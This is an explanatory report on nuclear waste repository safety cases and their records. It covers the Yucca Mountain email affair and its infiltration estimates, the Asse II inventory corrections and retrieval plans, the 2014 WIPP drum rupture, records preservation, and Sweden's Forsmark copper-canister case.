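In 2002 an international team that the Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA had assembled at the Department of Energy's request reported that the assessment's method was sound, but that the department had put more effort into showing compliance with the numerical limits than into explaining how the repository would behave. The same year the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, the independent body that Congress created to examine the department's science, judged the technical basis for the performance estimates to be weak to moderate. Both reviews assessed the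 argument and the science without trying to retrace every figure.

### The emails

The emails came to light because the NRC required the department to put all its relevant documents in an electronic database, the Licensing Support Network, before it applied for a licence, so that Nevada and the other parties could search them. In August 2004, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General, the NRC found that the department had not reviewed about 4 million archived emails by people who had left the project. The department set up a team to read them. In November a screener for the contractor Bechtel SAIC found 18 messages, written between 1998 and 2000, in which employees of the Survey discussed getting round quality assurance. The company gave them to its lawyers, and the department's managers learned of them only in March 2005. On 16 March the Department of Energy (2005) announced that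 an employee of the Survey had indicated in emails that he had fabricated documentation of his work.

The department later published a selection of the messages. In April 1999 somebody asked whether it would be worth creating a notebook and back-dating it. In January 2000, before an audit, a sender admitted that no scientific notebook existed for the infiltration work and considered making one up. In March 2000 a sender who had to supply installation dates for some programs did not know them and replied, "I've made up the dates and names". In January 2001 two colleagues discussed lying about when they had run a software comparison and changing the dates on the files.

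Members of Congress from Nevada treated the messages as proof of fraudulent science. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Yucca Mountain Project* (2005), subcommittee chairman Jon Porter suggested that the site decisions might rest on "science fiction". His colleague Shelly Berkley quoted an email whose author had deleted four lines from the official version of a rainfall file and kept two versions of the files, one to satisfy quality assurance and one for the real calculations. She took this to mean the author had removed information that did not suit the conclusions. In the full email, the author explains that the program using the file stopped reading at 30 September 1994 and never used those lines. The deletion would not have changed the result, but an auditor who asked for the file behind the calculation would have got a slightly different one.

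Quality assurance rules sometimes made the record less accurate. One author had to explain why the team had chosen seven present-day weather stations to represent future climates. A colleague had picked them for scientific reasons, but his results had no tracking number, so quality assurance staff would not let the author cite them. To get the data package approved, the author had to state, falsely, that the choice was arbitrary. The only true account was in an email in which the author told the colleague this and asked him to destroy the message.

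Other emails attracted less attention at the hearing but bear more directly on the results. In May 1998 one author described a fault in the air temperatures that had made the simulated future climates too cool, and was keeping quiet about it to avoid looking bad. In May 2002 an author explained that the input ranges for the uncertainty analysis had been best guesses, and that the team had narrowed most of them because the range of results looked too wide. For the rate at which saturated bedrock lets water through, the top of the range had been about 10,000 times the bottom, and the team reduced this to about 1,000 times. Nobody had documented the change. In June 2004 an author conceded that the team was supposed to be checking the old infiltration result against field data but was choosing a new model in the hope that it would match the old result.

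### The investigations and the bill

The inspectors general of the Energy and Interior departments opened a joint criminal inquiry. ENN's *No Criminal Charges in Yucca E-Mail Controversy* reported that the United States attorney for Nevada had declined to prosecute. The Interior inspector general concluded in May 2006 that conduct described in several questionable emails either had not happened or could not be substantiated. One of the people who wrote the emails had testified to Congress under oath that he had never falsified any project document.

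The fullest account is the Department of Energy's *Root Cause Analysis Report In Response to Condition Report 5223* (2007). The investigating team searched more than 900,000 emails by keyword, read over 50,000, and interviewed more than 40 people. The team also examined the software, model reports and notebooks and found no evidence that anyone had falsified them as the emails suggested. To avoid interfering with the criminal inquiry, it did not speak to the people who wrote the emails or their supervisors and had no access to the Survey's internal records, so its finding covers only what the project's archive could show.

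The team judged traceability much more harshly. The infiltration reports had not met the project's own requirements, and a separate review had listed about 100 problems with traceability and transparency in the data sets, codes and outputs. Some data had apparently disappeared, and attempts in 2004 and 2005 to assemble the files needed to rerun the model had failed. The department reproduced all the results in March 2006, after consulting the Survey. The Nuclear Energy Agency's working group had proposed in 1997 that an independent team should be able to reproduce an analysis from its record. The model failed that test because the department could repeat the work only with help from the agency that had done it.

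The department also tested five reports by other laboratories and contractors, asking independent assessors to reproduce the results from the archive alone. The assessors reproduced the results of three, and those of the other two only after deficiencies in the material were corrected. Poor records were therefore not confined to the Survey's group, though the team found no problems as serious elsewhere.

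The team blamed the department's senior managers, who had not set quality expectations for the infiltration work or held anyone to them. Thirty-five condition reports were filed on that work after the project had reviewed and accepted it. As early as 1988, seventeen Survey employees, including one who later joined the infiltration team, had written to complain about the quality assurance rules. The team thought the emails reflected frustration with paperwork, deadlines, budgets and competition from the national laboratories.

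Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had reported persistent quality problems at the project as early as 2004, according to its report *Yucca Mountain* (2006). *Yucca Mountain Project* (2007) then added up the cost of the affair. For the fiscal years 2005 and 2006, the agencies estimated nearly $4.2 million for reviews and investigations, about $16 million for scientific rework and about $340,000 for training. The rework included $10.7 million for a replacement infiltration model from the Department of Energy's Sandia National Laboratories. The largest training item was $210,000 for an email template and instruction in using it, and the Survey's one-day seminar on quality assurance cost $54,000. The department planned to spend another $5.1 million in 2007, for a total of roughly $26 million. GAO did not verify the figures and warned that some of the work might have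 happened anyway.

### Whether the number was wrong

The department's position in February 2006 was that the infiltration estimates were sound whatever the state of the paperwork, and its press office announced the finding under the title *Technical Report Confirms Reliability of Yucca Mountain Technical Work* (2006). The argument was that independent methods had given similar answers. These are the figures that the Department of Energy set beside the Survey's for the present climate:

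| Estimate | Net infiltration, mm a year |
|---|---|
| The Survey's model | 3.6 (low case 1.2, high case 8.8) |
| Chloride in underground water, which gets saltier as more of the rain evaporates | 7 to 14 |
| Calcite that seeping water left in fractures | 5.9 (range 2 to 20) |
| Carbon-14 in water trapped above the water table | 8.2 |
| Five outside experts, 1997 | 8.7 (range 3.9 to 11.3) |

Infiltration is also between 1 and 10 per cent of rainfall across much of the dry American West, and the Survey's figures fall in that range for all three climates. This is good evidence against any gross error, because a fabricated model would have been unlikely to match so closely.

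The agreement is looser than the press release suggested. Every other estimate in the table has a middle value above the Survey's, in most cases about twice as high. The estimates were also not all independent, since the chloride and calcite figures came from the project's own reports, and the expert who built a separate model to check the Survey's used the same weather data. Most importantly, the comparisons concern averages, while the performance assessment used maps because it matters whether water enters above the tunnels or somewhere else. Agreement on an average does not show that the map is right. The 1997 expert panel accepted the general pattern of infiltration but thought the model missed some local variation, such as higher rates under thin soil.

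Rerunning the model was even weaker evidence. It showed that the code and input files produced the published maps, but it would have repeated any mistake in the files. The narrowed input ranges are the clearest example. If they were too narrow, the rerun would reproduce the same overconfidence, and comparing averages would not detect it. To judge whether the team had good reasons for changing the ranges, a reviewer would have needed a record of those reasons.

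A defender of the Survey's work could fairly reply that most of the invented details had no bearing on the physics, since a false installation date on a form does not change how fast rain soaks into the ground. In the Las Vegas Sun's *Nuclear review board will reserve Yucca judgment*, B. John Garrick, the chairman of the Technical Review Board, said that the effect of changing one parameter was unclear because the department's estimates rested on ranges of values, and that quality assurance problems might or might not matter to the technical findings.

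A bad record does not make a result false, but it removes one reason to believe it. At Yucca Mountain, outside evidence still supported the claim that a few millimetres of water a year, perhaps ten or so, enter the mountain on average. It did not support the individual maps or the width of the uncertainty, which the assessment also needed. An applicant for a licence has to prove its case, and the Department of Energy could hardly have defended the old maps under cross-examination by Nevada's lawyers. In March 2007 the department's *DOE Releases Root Cause Analysis Relating to USGS Emails* (2007) stated that Sandia's task was to "verify or replace" the Survey's work.

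Sandia's model put considerably more water into the mountain than the earlier estimates had. In the licence application, the department gave the wettest of the new maps little weight because they fitted temperature and chloride measurements in the rock poorly. It documented this reasoning, so a reviewer could dispute it. The calculated average dose peaked at about 0.002 millisieverts a year in the first 10,000 years and about 0.02 afterwards, far below either limit. Evidently the infiltration estimate could change a lot without bringing the dose near the limits, but nobody could have relied on that before doing the new work.

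### The application, the halt and the staff's findings

The department applied for permission to build in June 2008, and the NRC accepted the application for review that September. Nevada and other parties raised several hundred objections, and the NRC's licensing boards admitted nearly 300 for hearing. By then the Licensing Support Network held several million documents.

The hearing on the merits never took place. The Obama administration decided against the site, and in March 2010 the department asked to withdraw its application. A licensing board refused because the law required the NRC to reach a decision. The commissioners split evenly on whether to overrule the board, and in 2011 they suspended the proceeding for lack of money. The NRC also shut down the document network, and only later moved the collection to its public online library. In August 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington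 ordered the NRC to continue the review until its remaining funds ran out.

The NRC's staff published the last volumes of the safety evaluation, NUREG-1949, in January 2015. They found that the department had shown with reasonable expectation that the repository would meet the dose limits after closure, and that the application met nearly all the other requirements. They did not recommend authorising construction, because the department lacked permanent control of the land, which would take an act of Congress, and the water rights it needed, which Nevada had refused. They also wanted a supplement to the environmental impact statement, and completed it themselves in 2016.

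The evaluation is the staff's opinion and is not a licence. No judge has heard the parties' objections, including those to the new infiltration model, so the regulator's own staff and contractors are the only outside readers who have examined the rebuilt record and reached conclusions about it.

In 2026 Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law allows. According to the Homeland Security News Wire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse*, the licensing proceeding remains suspended and the repository has no construction permit or opening date. Spent fuel stays at the reactors, and the country's one working deep repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, takes only waste from weapons programmes.

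The present administration is looking for sites elsewhere. In late July the Department of Energy announced preliminary agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho, which could host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses" that would handle fuel from fabrication to disposal. It had reviewed 28 applications from 26 states, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *‘Yucca Mountain is dead’*. A few days later Nevada's two senators reintroduced a bill to repeal the site's status and revoke the licensing proceeding. Portuondo (2026), in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*, noted that the bill fitted the White House's plan. Similar bills in 2018, 2019 and 2024 did not become law. The Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’* reported that a department spokesperson had told a Las Vegas newspaper that Congress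 would probably have to change the clause that makes Yucca Mountain the only site.

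## Asse II and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant: when records and buried waste disagree

The disputed paperwork at Yucca Mountain described a site that held no waste, so errors in it cost money and damaged credibility but harmed nobody. Asse II in Germany and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico, both in salt, already have drums of waste underground, and the operators of both sites found that some of their records on those drums were wrong.

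### A research mine full of waste

Asse II is an old potash and rock-salt mine near Wolfenbüttel in Lower Saxony. Mining ended in 1964. In 1965 a state research institute, later called Helmholtz Zentrum München, took over the mine for the federal research ministry to study how to store radioactive waste in salt. Between 1967 and 1978 its staff placed about 126,000 drums in 13 chambers, holding some 47,000 cubic metres of low- and intermediate-level waste. The official term was *Versuchseinlagerung*, or trial emplacement, but ARL, a German academy for spatial planning, points out that the trial took in nearly all of West Germany's waste of those two classes.

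Because the mine counted as a research facility, the authorities supervised it under mining law. The institute never had to show a nuclear regulator that the waste would stay isolated after closure, and nobody wrote a modern long-term safety case before disposal began. In several chambers, staff tipped drums off a loader down a slope and covered them with loose salt. This was quick and kept the workers' radiation doses low, but nobody can now say where a particular drum lies.

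The miners had cut the southern chambers very close to the edge of the salt. Salt creep, which counts in favour of the salt at Gorleben, did harm here because the salt moved into the large open chambers and loosened the thin wall between the mine and the wet rock outside. Salt water has entered since 1988, at roughly 12 cubic metres a day in recent years. The water is saturated with common salt and cannot dissolve more, but it can still attack the potash minerals in the mine.

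### Counting the drums again

In June 2008 the public learned that staff had found brine containing caesium-137 in the mine and had pumped it to a deeper level without a permit under nuclear law. That September the federal government and Lower Saxony agreed to treat the mine as a nuclear facility, and on 1 January 2009 the Federal Office for Radiation Protection replaced the institute as operator.

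The office inherited an inventory that the institute had compiled largely from the papers nuclear power stations and research centres had sent with their drums decades earlier. In August 2009 the federal environment ministry announced that the mine held about 28 kilograms of plutonium, not 9.6. The new figure came from re-examining the documents, without opening any drums.

The effect of a threefold error like this depends on how much plutonium the mine's brine can dissolve. A model of the mine's future starts from the quantity of each radioactive element in the chambers. If plutonium dissolved freely in the brine, three times as much would give three times the calculated dose from plutonium. If the brine can hold only a little, the concentration stays the same and the release lasts longer. An analyst therefore has to know how plutonium behaves in that particular brine before calling the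 error harmless, and that behavior depends on what else is in the drums.

A second correction followed in 2010. The official count of intermediate-level drums had been 1,293, all in one chamber on the 511-metre level. About 14,800 packages in the low-level chambers turned out to contain intermediate-level waste too, inside thick concrete shields. Staff had classified the packages by the dose rate at the outer surface, which the concrete lowered. Each entry was correct under the acceptance rule, but anyone relying on the totals would have badly underestimated the intermediate-level waste in the mine.

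The latest official description of the inventory is the government's answer to questions from the opposition party AfD, published in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Fortgang, Kostenentwicklung und Verwaltungssteuerung bei der Rückholung der radioaktiven Abfälle* (2026). The packages weigh about 89,000 tonnes, made up of 47,000 tonnes of containers, 15,000 of cement and other fixing material, and 27,000 of waste. The waste falls into 42 groups. The largest by far is "mixed waste", at 11,000 tonnes, so the category gives very little information about roughly two fifths of the waste.

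The government maintains that the material data in the institute's 2004 report still hold, partly because staff have compared them with the original papers from the 1960s and 1970s. This comparison can reveal copying mistakes, but not contents that a producer declared wrongly in 1971, because the false declaration is itself the original paper. The operator is buying a new waste database with a documented procedure and a bookkeeping system for the retrieval period.

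Physical checks have barely begun. In late 2025 the present operator, the federal company BGE, put a camera into the intermediate-level chamber for the first time in decades. Bayern Innovativ's *BGE inspects storage chamber 8a in the Asse for the first time* (2025) reported that most drums were intact, some were dented, and no waste had leaked out. BGE had applied in 2018 for permission to look, according to the AfD's questions. A camera and a dose-rate meter can confirm the number and condition of the drums, but their contents are known only from records until somebody takes the drums out.

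### The choice to dig it up

In January 2010 the Federal Office for Radiation Protection published a comparison of three ways to close the mine: bringing all the waste to the surface, moving it into new chambers deeper in the same salt, or leaving it in place and filling the remaining space with special concrete and a magnesium chloride solution. The office judged each option on safety during the work, long-term safety, the consequences if the inflow got out of control, feasibility and time. Retrieval came out best, mainly because, given what it knew then, the office expected to be able to demonstrate long-term safety only for that option.

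Germany chose to remove the waste from Asse II because it doubted that anyone could write a convincing safety case for leaving it there. The doubt came from the loosened rock and the uncertain path of the water as well as from the inventory. There is a serious argument against retrieval. Retrieval exposes workers to a definite dose to spare future people an uncertain one, and it keeps an unstable mine open for decades, during which the water may break through. The retrieved waste will also need another repository with its own safety case.

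Parliament settled the question for the time being in 2013 by amending the Atomic Energy Act. Under section 57b, the operator must close the mine without delay, after first retrieving the waste. It must stop the retrieval if continuing becomes unjustifiable for the population or the workers, for instance because the operator cannot keep to the dose limits or the inflow has grown beyond control. BGE, which took over from the federal office in April 2017, would make that decision, and the federal regulator would review it. The criteria for calling an inflow uncontrollable were still in draft in June 2026. The environment ministry had asked its advisory commission for an opinion on them in October 2025.

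### Retrieval in 2026

In 2020, BGE planned to start retrieving the waste in 2033. In April 2026 it dropped that date without setting a new one. According to BGE's *Construction of Asse 5 shaft pushes back retrieval* (2026), a new shaft must be built first to lower the machines and bring up the waste. Workers are to begin clearing the site in 2031, and the company expects the hoist to be ready in 2039. Miners can start to excavate the separate retrieval mine only after that, so the first drum will probably come up in the 2040s. BGE blames more difficult geology than it expected and delays in buying land.

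Licensing is also at an early stage. BGE filed the first of several applications in June 2025 and plans to apply for the intermediate-level chamber in autumn 2027 and for the 725-metre level in early 2029. It has bought only about half of the land for the waste treatment plant and interim store. The Niedersächsisches Umweltministerium will decide on the licences. In its *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, the state minister, Christian Meyer, insists that nobody may call retrieval into question and asks BGE for documents that his staff can actually review.

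The project cost about €740 million from 2022 to 2025, and BGE budgeted another €269 million for 2026. The government told the Bundestag that it cannot estimate the total cost, because nobody yet knows how much work retrieval will take.

The water has been just as hard to plan for. For years BGE caught most of it at one collection point on the 658-metre level. The flow there began to fall in August 2022 and stopped in October 2024, as the water flowed to lower parts of the mine, where staff collected it instead. The total stayed about the same. In BGE's *On the trail of salt water* (2026), Iris Graffunder, chair of the management board, compared the search for the new paths to a game of cat and mouse. Since March 2026 staff have again collected the brine on the 658-metre level.

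If the inflow becomes uncontrollable, the emergency plan is to flood the mine deliberately with magnesium chloride solution, which could delay and reduce the escape of radioactive atoms. BGE intends to store about 1.2 million cubic metres of the solution in a cavern elsewhere. The liquid and its transport would cost about €173 million, and thirty years of storage about €321 million. BGE is calculating the doses that would result from flooding, using a model of the overlying rock that was rebuilt with data from a new seismic survey. About sixty years after the first drum arrived, the mine thus has some of the elements of a safety case for a flood that BGE is trying to avoid.

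### WIPP and its certificate

At WIPP in New Mexico, the safety argument came before the waste. The Department of Energy runs the site, which consists of rooms 660 metres down in thick, flat beds of salt east of the Pecos River. Congress made the EPA responsible for judging its long-term safety, and the agency certified it in May 1998. Since March 1999 WIPP has taken what the law calls transuranic waste, mostly clothing, tools and sludges contaminated with plutonium and similar elements from making nuclear weapons.

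The rule for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant mainly limits total releases, whereas the rule for Yucca Mountain limits dose. Over 10,000 years, the chance that cumulative releases exceed a fixed quantity must be below one in ten, and the chance that they exceed ten times that quantity must be below one in a thousand. The Department of Energy has to show the whole curve of probabilities for releases of different sizes. Because the salt is dry and tight, nearly all the calculated releases come from people drilling for oil and gas. Most regulators avoid putting a probability on such drilling, but the EPA told the department to assume that it would continue at the rate of the past hundred years in the surrounding basin.

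Two of the four conditions in the 1998 certificate dealt with waste records. They require each site that sends drums to have the EPA's approval for its quality assurance and for its methods of determining what the drums contain. The long-term assessment also depends on the total amount of paper, wood, plastic and rubber in the waste, because these can rot and produce gas. The assessment capped them at 20,000 tonnes for the whole repository, and workers put sacks of magnesium oxide on top of the drums to absorb the carbon dioxide.

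Congress required the department to apply for recertification every five years after the first waste arrived, so the department must update the inventory and the models each time. The EPA renewed the certificate in 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022, but Congress gave the agency no authority over the daily handling of drums. The department itself supervises nuclear safety during operations, and the state of New Mexico issues a permit for the chemical hazards.

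### How one drum burst

On the night of 14 February 2014, a drum from Los Alamos National Laboratory ruptured underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. The events that led to the rupture began more than a year earlier, when a packing instruction was reworded.

1. Decades of plutonium recovery with nitric acid had left Los Alamos with drums of damp nitrate salts. WIPP does not accept free liquid, so contract workers had to open the drums and mix the contents with an absorbent. They were in a hurry, because the laboratory had promised the state that thousands of cubic metres of waste would leave its hilltop by the end of June 2014.
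2. The laboratory's specialists had recommended a mineral absorbent of the kind that some cat litter consists of. In 2012 staff revised the packing procedure so that it called for an organic one. The usual explanation is a slip in taking notes, "an organic" for "inorganic". The people who approved the revision did not catch it.
3. The packers followed the procedure and used a cat litter made from wheat.
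4. Nitrate salts supply oxygen to anything that burns, and wheat is a fuel. The mixture, to which packers had also added an organic acid neutraliser, began to react slowly and give off heat. A reaction of this kind speeds up steeply as it warms, while a drum loses heat only in proportion to how much hotter it is than the air, so past a certain temperature it cannot cool itself.
5. The staff who certified the drum for shipment relied on X-rays, gas samples and the written history of that type of waste. None of these would tell wheat from clay, and the written history did not mention wheat. On paper the drum held no ignitable material, and WIPP accepted it at the end of January.
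6. About ten weeks after packing, gas pressure forced the lid open. Hot material shot out and set fire to plastic packaging nearby, including the sacks that held the magnesium oxide for the long-term case.
7. An air monitor raised the alarm at about 11.14 p.m. and the ventilation began to switch to its filters. Some contaminated air leaked past the dampers that should have closed off the unfiltered route, and reached the surface.

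The Department of Energy investigated the release in two phases because nobody could enter the mine at first, as its *Accident Investigations of the February 14, 2014, Radiological Release* explains. The investigation board's first report, *Phase 1 Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014), came out in April and covered the escape of contaminated air and the response to it. The board found a "failure to fully understand, characterize, and control the radiological hazard", along with poor maintenance and management, according to East Idaho News' *Federal Investigators Issue Report on Radiation Leak at US Waste Dump*. Managers had taken about ten hours to tell the people on the surface to shelter.

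When inspectors reached the room on 30 April, they found signs of fire, and the board set up a team of fire specialists to help trace the source. A separate team, with leaders from several national laboratories, studied the chemistry and blamed an incompatible mixture in that single drum. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *DOE releases Investigation of Incident at WIPP by Technical Assessment Team* noted that Los Alamos was not among the team's listed members.

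Nobody was underground at the time, but 21 workers tested positive for contamination, with estimated doses below 0.1 millisieverts. The *Annual Report 2014* of CEMRC, a university monitoring centre in Carlsbad, described a small release of americium and plutonium to the environment. According to BTW Media, the EPA calculated a public dose below 0.01 millisieverts a year.

The disruption was far greater than the doses alone would suggest. WIPP placed no waste underground for almost three years, until January 2017. The department first estimated that recovery would cost about $240 million, but it cost more. Outside estimates that included the new ventilation system and the idle years came to about $2 billion. To settle the state's penalties, the department agreed to pay for about $74 million of roads and other projects in New Mexico.

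### Which safety argument failed

The operating case failed because it relied on acceptance rules to keep reactive drums out of the mine, and on filtered ventilation if something went wrong, and neither worked as intended. The long-term case hardly depends on either. It does not count the drums as a barrier, because the salt will eventually close in and crush them, and it includes no ventilation. A drum that bursts in 2014 instead of collapsing in 2100 does not change the calculated releases over 10,000 years. The department submitted its recertification application a few weeks after the accident, and the EPA approved it in 2017.

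The accident showed that the inventory, which both cases use, was wrong about a drum only weeks old. That is a fair reason to question the long-term case too, but the error has little effect on its result. A few tonnes of wheat count towards the limit on material that rots, and the total stays well below it. The assessors had also considered heat from chemical reactions in their list of FEPs and excluded it because it would have little effect on the repository as a whole. That was a reasonable judgement about the salt over thousands of years, but it did not protect someone standing next to a drum. A record in tonnes per category was good enough for the long-term case, but workers needed to know which materials shared a container.

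The accident still affected the long-term safety case by changing the repository's layout. Contamination slowed the maintenance that keeps salt tunnels open, roofs fell, and the department gave up the southern end of the mine. It then needed new rooms elsewhere, and the EPA has to assess every such change. The department also sealed off the areas that held several hundred similar drums from Los Alamos.

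### Records after closure

At Asse the operator needed reliable records about forty years after the event, in a rich country with intact archives and some of the original staff still alive. A repository's records may have to serve people who know nothing about it. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) began a project on this problem in 2011, and its waste committee urged programmes to manage records actively from the start in *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory across Generations* (2011). NEA (2015) added the practical reason that money is available while a repository is being built and may not be later.

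A safety case may not rely on records for more than a few centuries, but a regulator can still require them, as the EPA did at WIPP. The department had asked to assume that markers and archives would deter most drillers for several hundred years, which would have lowered the calculated releases. The EPA rejected that assumption in 1998 but still required the department to plan for granite markers, buried information rooms and copies of the records in archives elsewhere. Records also serve people who may want to dig to recover the waste or repair a barrier, and who should be able to make an informed choice.

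NEA's *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory Across Generations* (2019), the project's final report, recommends combining several tools because any single one will probably fail. They include archives, markers, museums, local customs, land-use registers, international agreements and two kinds of document. A key information file is a short text for a general reader, with copies in many places, that explains what lies underground and why it is dangerous. A set of essential records is a larger selection in which specialists could find the inventory, the drawings and the reasons for the main decisions. Future readers will need both the transparency of the file and the traceability of the records.

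Choosing which records to keep is hard because nobody knows what questions people will ask. The Los Alamos packers could have supplied the fact that mattered, the brand of cat litter, but no inventory form had a space for it. An archive that keeps everything, however, is slow to search. The French agency Andra, which also plans the deep repository Cigéo, has faced this problem at the Centre de la Manche, a surface site in Normandy that took low-level waste from 1969 to 1994 and is to be monitored for about 300 years. Andra wrote a summary of under 200 pages for the public and printed a detailed archive of about 11,000 documents on long-lasting paper, with one copy at the site and another in the national archives.

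Andra also tests its archive. Every ten years, starting in 2012, a group that includes outsiders tries to answer practical questions about the site using only the archived papers. In the first exercise, the number of documents reportedly got in the way, and Andra has since worked on ranking them by importance. This test is harder than the one the Department of Energy ran on its archive after the Yucca Mountain emails, because Andra's readers don't have to be specialists.

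Regulators have begun to turn such advice into obligations. For example, Finland's operating licence of October 2026 includes a condition on data storage. An NEA expert group on "awareness preservation" is still looking for new approaches. NEA (2025) describes its subject as how to pass knowledge about managing high-level waste to future generations. The Austrian Institute of Ecology's *Knowledge Preservation for Nuclear Waste Repositories* discusses "rolling stewardship", in which each generation watches over the waste and trains the next to do the same. Supporters of rolling stewardship think that people remember what they have to look after, but it depends on an unbroken line of caretakers, and a geological repository is meant to be safe without them.

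## Forsmark, Sweden: one safety case and two reviewers who disagreed

Sweden's design for a spent-fuel repository relies above all on a copper canister. On 23 January 2018 two public bodies sent the Swedish government their opinions on the design. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM), the nuclear regulator, recommended a licence. The Land and Environment Court in Nacka, near Stockholm, found the evidence on the canister insufficient. Both had examined the same safety case and applied the same limit on risk.

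### The KBS-3 design

The applicant was SKB, a company that belongs to the owners of Sweden's reactors. Its design is called KBS-3, after a 1983 report, and Finland's new repository uses it too.

The spent fuel goes into a cast-iron insert that carries the mechanical load, inside a 5-centimetre-thick copper shell that resists corrosion. Each canister is almost 5 metres long and just over a metre wide, and holds about 2 tonnes of fuel. Workers will lower each one into its own hole in the floor of a tunnel, about 470 metres down in crystalline rock, and pack bentonite clay around it. The clay swells as it takes up water, until dissolved substances can cross it only by diffusion. SKB plans to bury 12,000 tonnes of fuel in about 6,000 canisters, spaced so that the clay stays below 100 °C.

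Crystalline rock is strong, but water moves through its fractures. SKB therefore relies mainly on the canister for containment, with the clay and rock as backup. It chose Forsmark, on the coast north of Stockholm, partly because the rock there has few such fractures at depth. In its model of the site, almost 5,000 of the 6,000 holes touch no fracture that carries water.

### The risk limit and the safety case

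SSM's regulations limit the yearly risk of harmful effects to one in a million for a representative person in the most exposed group. The limit covers cancers and hereditary effects, so the factor for converting dose to risk is about 7 per cent per sievert, higher than the ICRP's 5 per cent for fatal cancer. At 7 per cent, a risk of one in a million corresponds to a dose of about 0.014 millisieverts a year, roughly a hundredth of Sweden's natural background and a tenth of the early limit at Yucca Mountain. In its guidance, SSM asks for a detailed risk analysis for the first thousand years and a quantitative one up to about 100,000 years. Beyond that, up to a million years, the calculated risk is only one indicator among several.

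SKB submitted its safety case, SR-Site, with its licence application in March 2011. The main report, SKB's *Long-term safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2011), runs to almost 900 pages in three volumes and draws on a large set of supporting reports. SKB divided the work into eleven steps. In the early steps, it listed the features, events and processes (FEPs), described the repository at the moment of emplacement, and documented each process under a fixed set of headings, ending with how to model it.

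SKB then gave each barrier a set of safety functions and tied most of them to a quantity that can be measured or calculated. The canister counts as a corrosion barrier as long as some copper still covers its whole surface. It must also withstand a pressure of 45 megapascals and a 5-centimetre sideways shift of the rock. The buffer's hydraulic conductivity, a measure of how easily water passes through it, must stay below 10⁻¹² metres per second. With these criteria, SKB could check which functions would hold over a million years.

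For its expected scenario, SKB assumed that the last 120,000-year ice age cycle would repeat for a million years. It also calculated a variant with global warming. The load on a canister is heaviest when a thick ice sheet covers the site. Groundwater then contributes 4.5 megapascals, the ice 26 and the swelling clay 13, for a total of 43.5, just below the limit of 45. SKB based its other scenarios on the three ways a canister could fail: corrosion, pressure and earthquakes. It ruled out failure by pressure and calculated that earthquakes would break an average of 0.08 canisters in a million years, which left corrosion as the main concern.

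### How SKB calculated the corrosion

SKB used a figure of 47 millimetres of sound copper for corrosion after loss of the clay. To survive a million years, a shell that thick must lose less than 47 millionths of a millimetre a year. No experiment can run for that long, so SKB argued instead that copper corrodes only as fast as corrosive substances reach it. Once the groundwater has used up the oxygen left from construction, the important one is sulphide, a dissolved form of sulphur that some bacteria produce.

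SKB estimated, for example, that rusting steel left in the tunnels would release hydrogen, on which bacteria could live, and that they would make at most 353 moles of sulphide per canister. Each mole of sulphide converts two moles of copper into copper sulphide, so the bacteria would use up about 700 moles of copper, or 5 litres of metal. Spread over a canister's surface of about 18 square metres, that is a layer 0.3 millimetres thick. SKB (2016), in a corrected edition of the second volume, gives these results for a canister whose clay stays in place:

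| Cause of corrosion | Calculated depth |
|---|---|
| Everything in the first 1,000 years, mostly trapped oxygen | Under 1 mm |
| Sulphide in groundwater, worst hole, over a million years | 0.6 mm |
| The same, with the highest sulphide value measured at the site in every hole | 7.8 mm |
| Sulphide that bacteria make from organic matter in the clay, over a million years | About 3 mm |
| Sulphide that bacteria make with hydrogen from steel, over a million years | 0.3 mm |
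| Sum of all processes, over a million years | Under 5 mm |

SKB called the 7.8 millimetres totally unrealistic and left them out of the sum. Even if counted, they would equal only about a sixth of the shell's thickness.

A canister is more likely to fail if it loses the bentonite clay around it. Meltwater from an ice sheet contains very little salt, and bentonite in contact with it can break up into fine particles that water flowing through a fracture carries away. SKB estimated that this could happen in about one hole in a hundred within a million years. Water would then flow past the copper and bring sulphide much faster. On average, 0.12 of the 6,000 canisters would fail by corrosion within a million years in the central case, and 1.2 under the least favourable combination of assumptions.

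One water sample strongly affects these figures. Its sulphide concentration is the highest SKB measured at Forsmark, about ten times the next highest. When SKB left it out, the expected number of failures fell by about half, and when SKB added a second sample with the same value, the number nearly doubled. With the average concentration in every hole, no canister failed. Canisters failed only when the fastest flow and the most sulphide occurred in the same hole for the whole million years. SKB's assumption that both stay constant is pessimistic, because concentrations would probably vary over time.

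The calculated doses are also small. In the central case, the mean dose from corrosion failures peaks at 0.00018 millisieverts a year, about an eightieth of the limit. Across the six combinations of water flow and clay loss that SKB carried through to a dose, the peak works out at between 0.0007 and 0.0015 millisieverts a year for each failed canister. Reaching the limit would therefore take roughly nine to twenty such failures among the 6,000 canisters. This estimate applies to canisters in the wettest holes, where the clay is gone. A canister that failed inside intact clay would release much less, so more would have to fail to reach the limit.

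SKB also calculated the doses that would result if barriers were missing from the start, including a case with a large opening in every canister. In most of these cases, doses fell below natural background after about 10,000 years. This shows how much protection the rock and clay can provide, but background is about a hundred times the regulatory limit, so doses below background could still exceed the limit.

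### Whether water alone corrodes copper

The supply argument fails if the water itself can attack copper, because a repository below the water table has no shortage of water. In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist of the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm ran an experiment and concluded that it can. His evidence was hydrogen, which copper would release if it took oxygen from water molecules.

According to standard chemistry, this reaction should barely occur. Making copper oxide from copper and water at 25 °C takes about 90 kilojoules per mole, so the reaction stops when the hydrogen pressure reaches roughly 10⁻¹⁶ of an atmosphere. Hultquist and his colleagues measured far more hydrogen than that and argued that the textbooks leave out a corrosion product. Their critics replied that the hydrogen could have come from other sources, since copper can contain hydrogen from its manufacture and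 steel vessels also release some. They said a convincing experiment would also have to find the matching amount of corroded copper.

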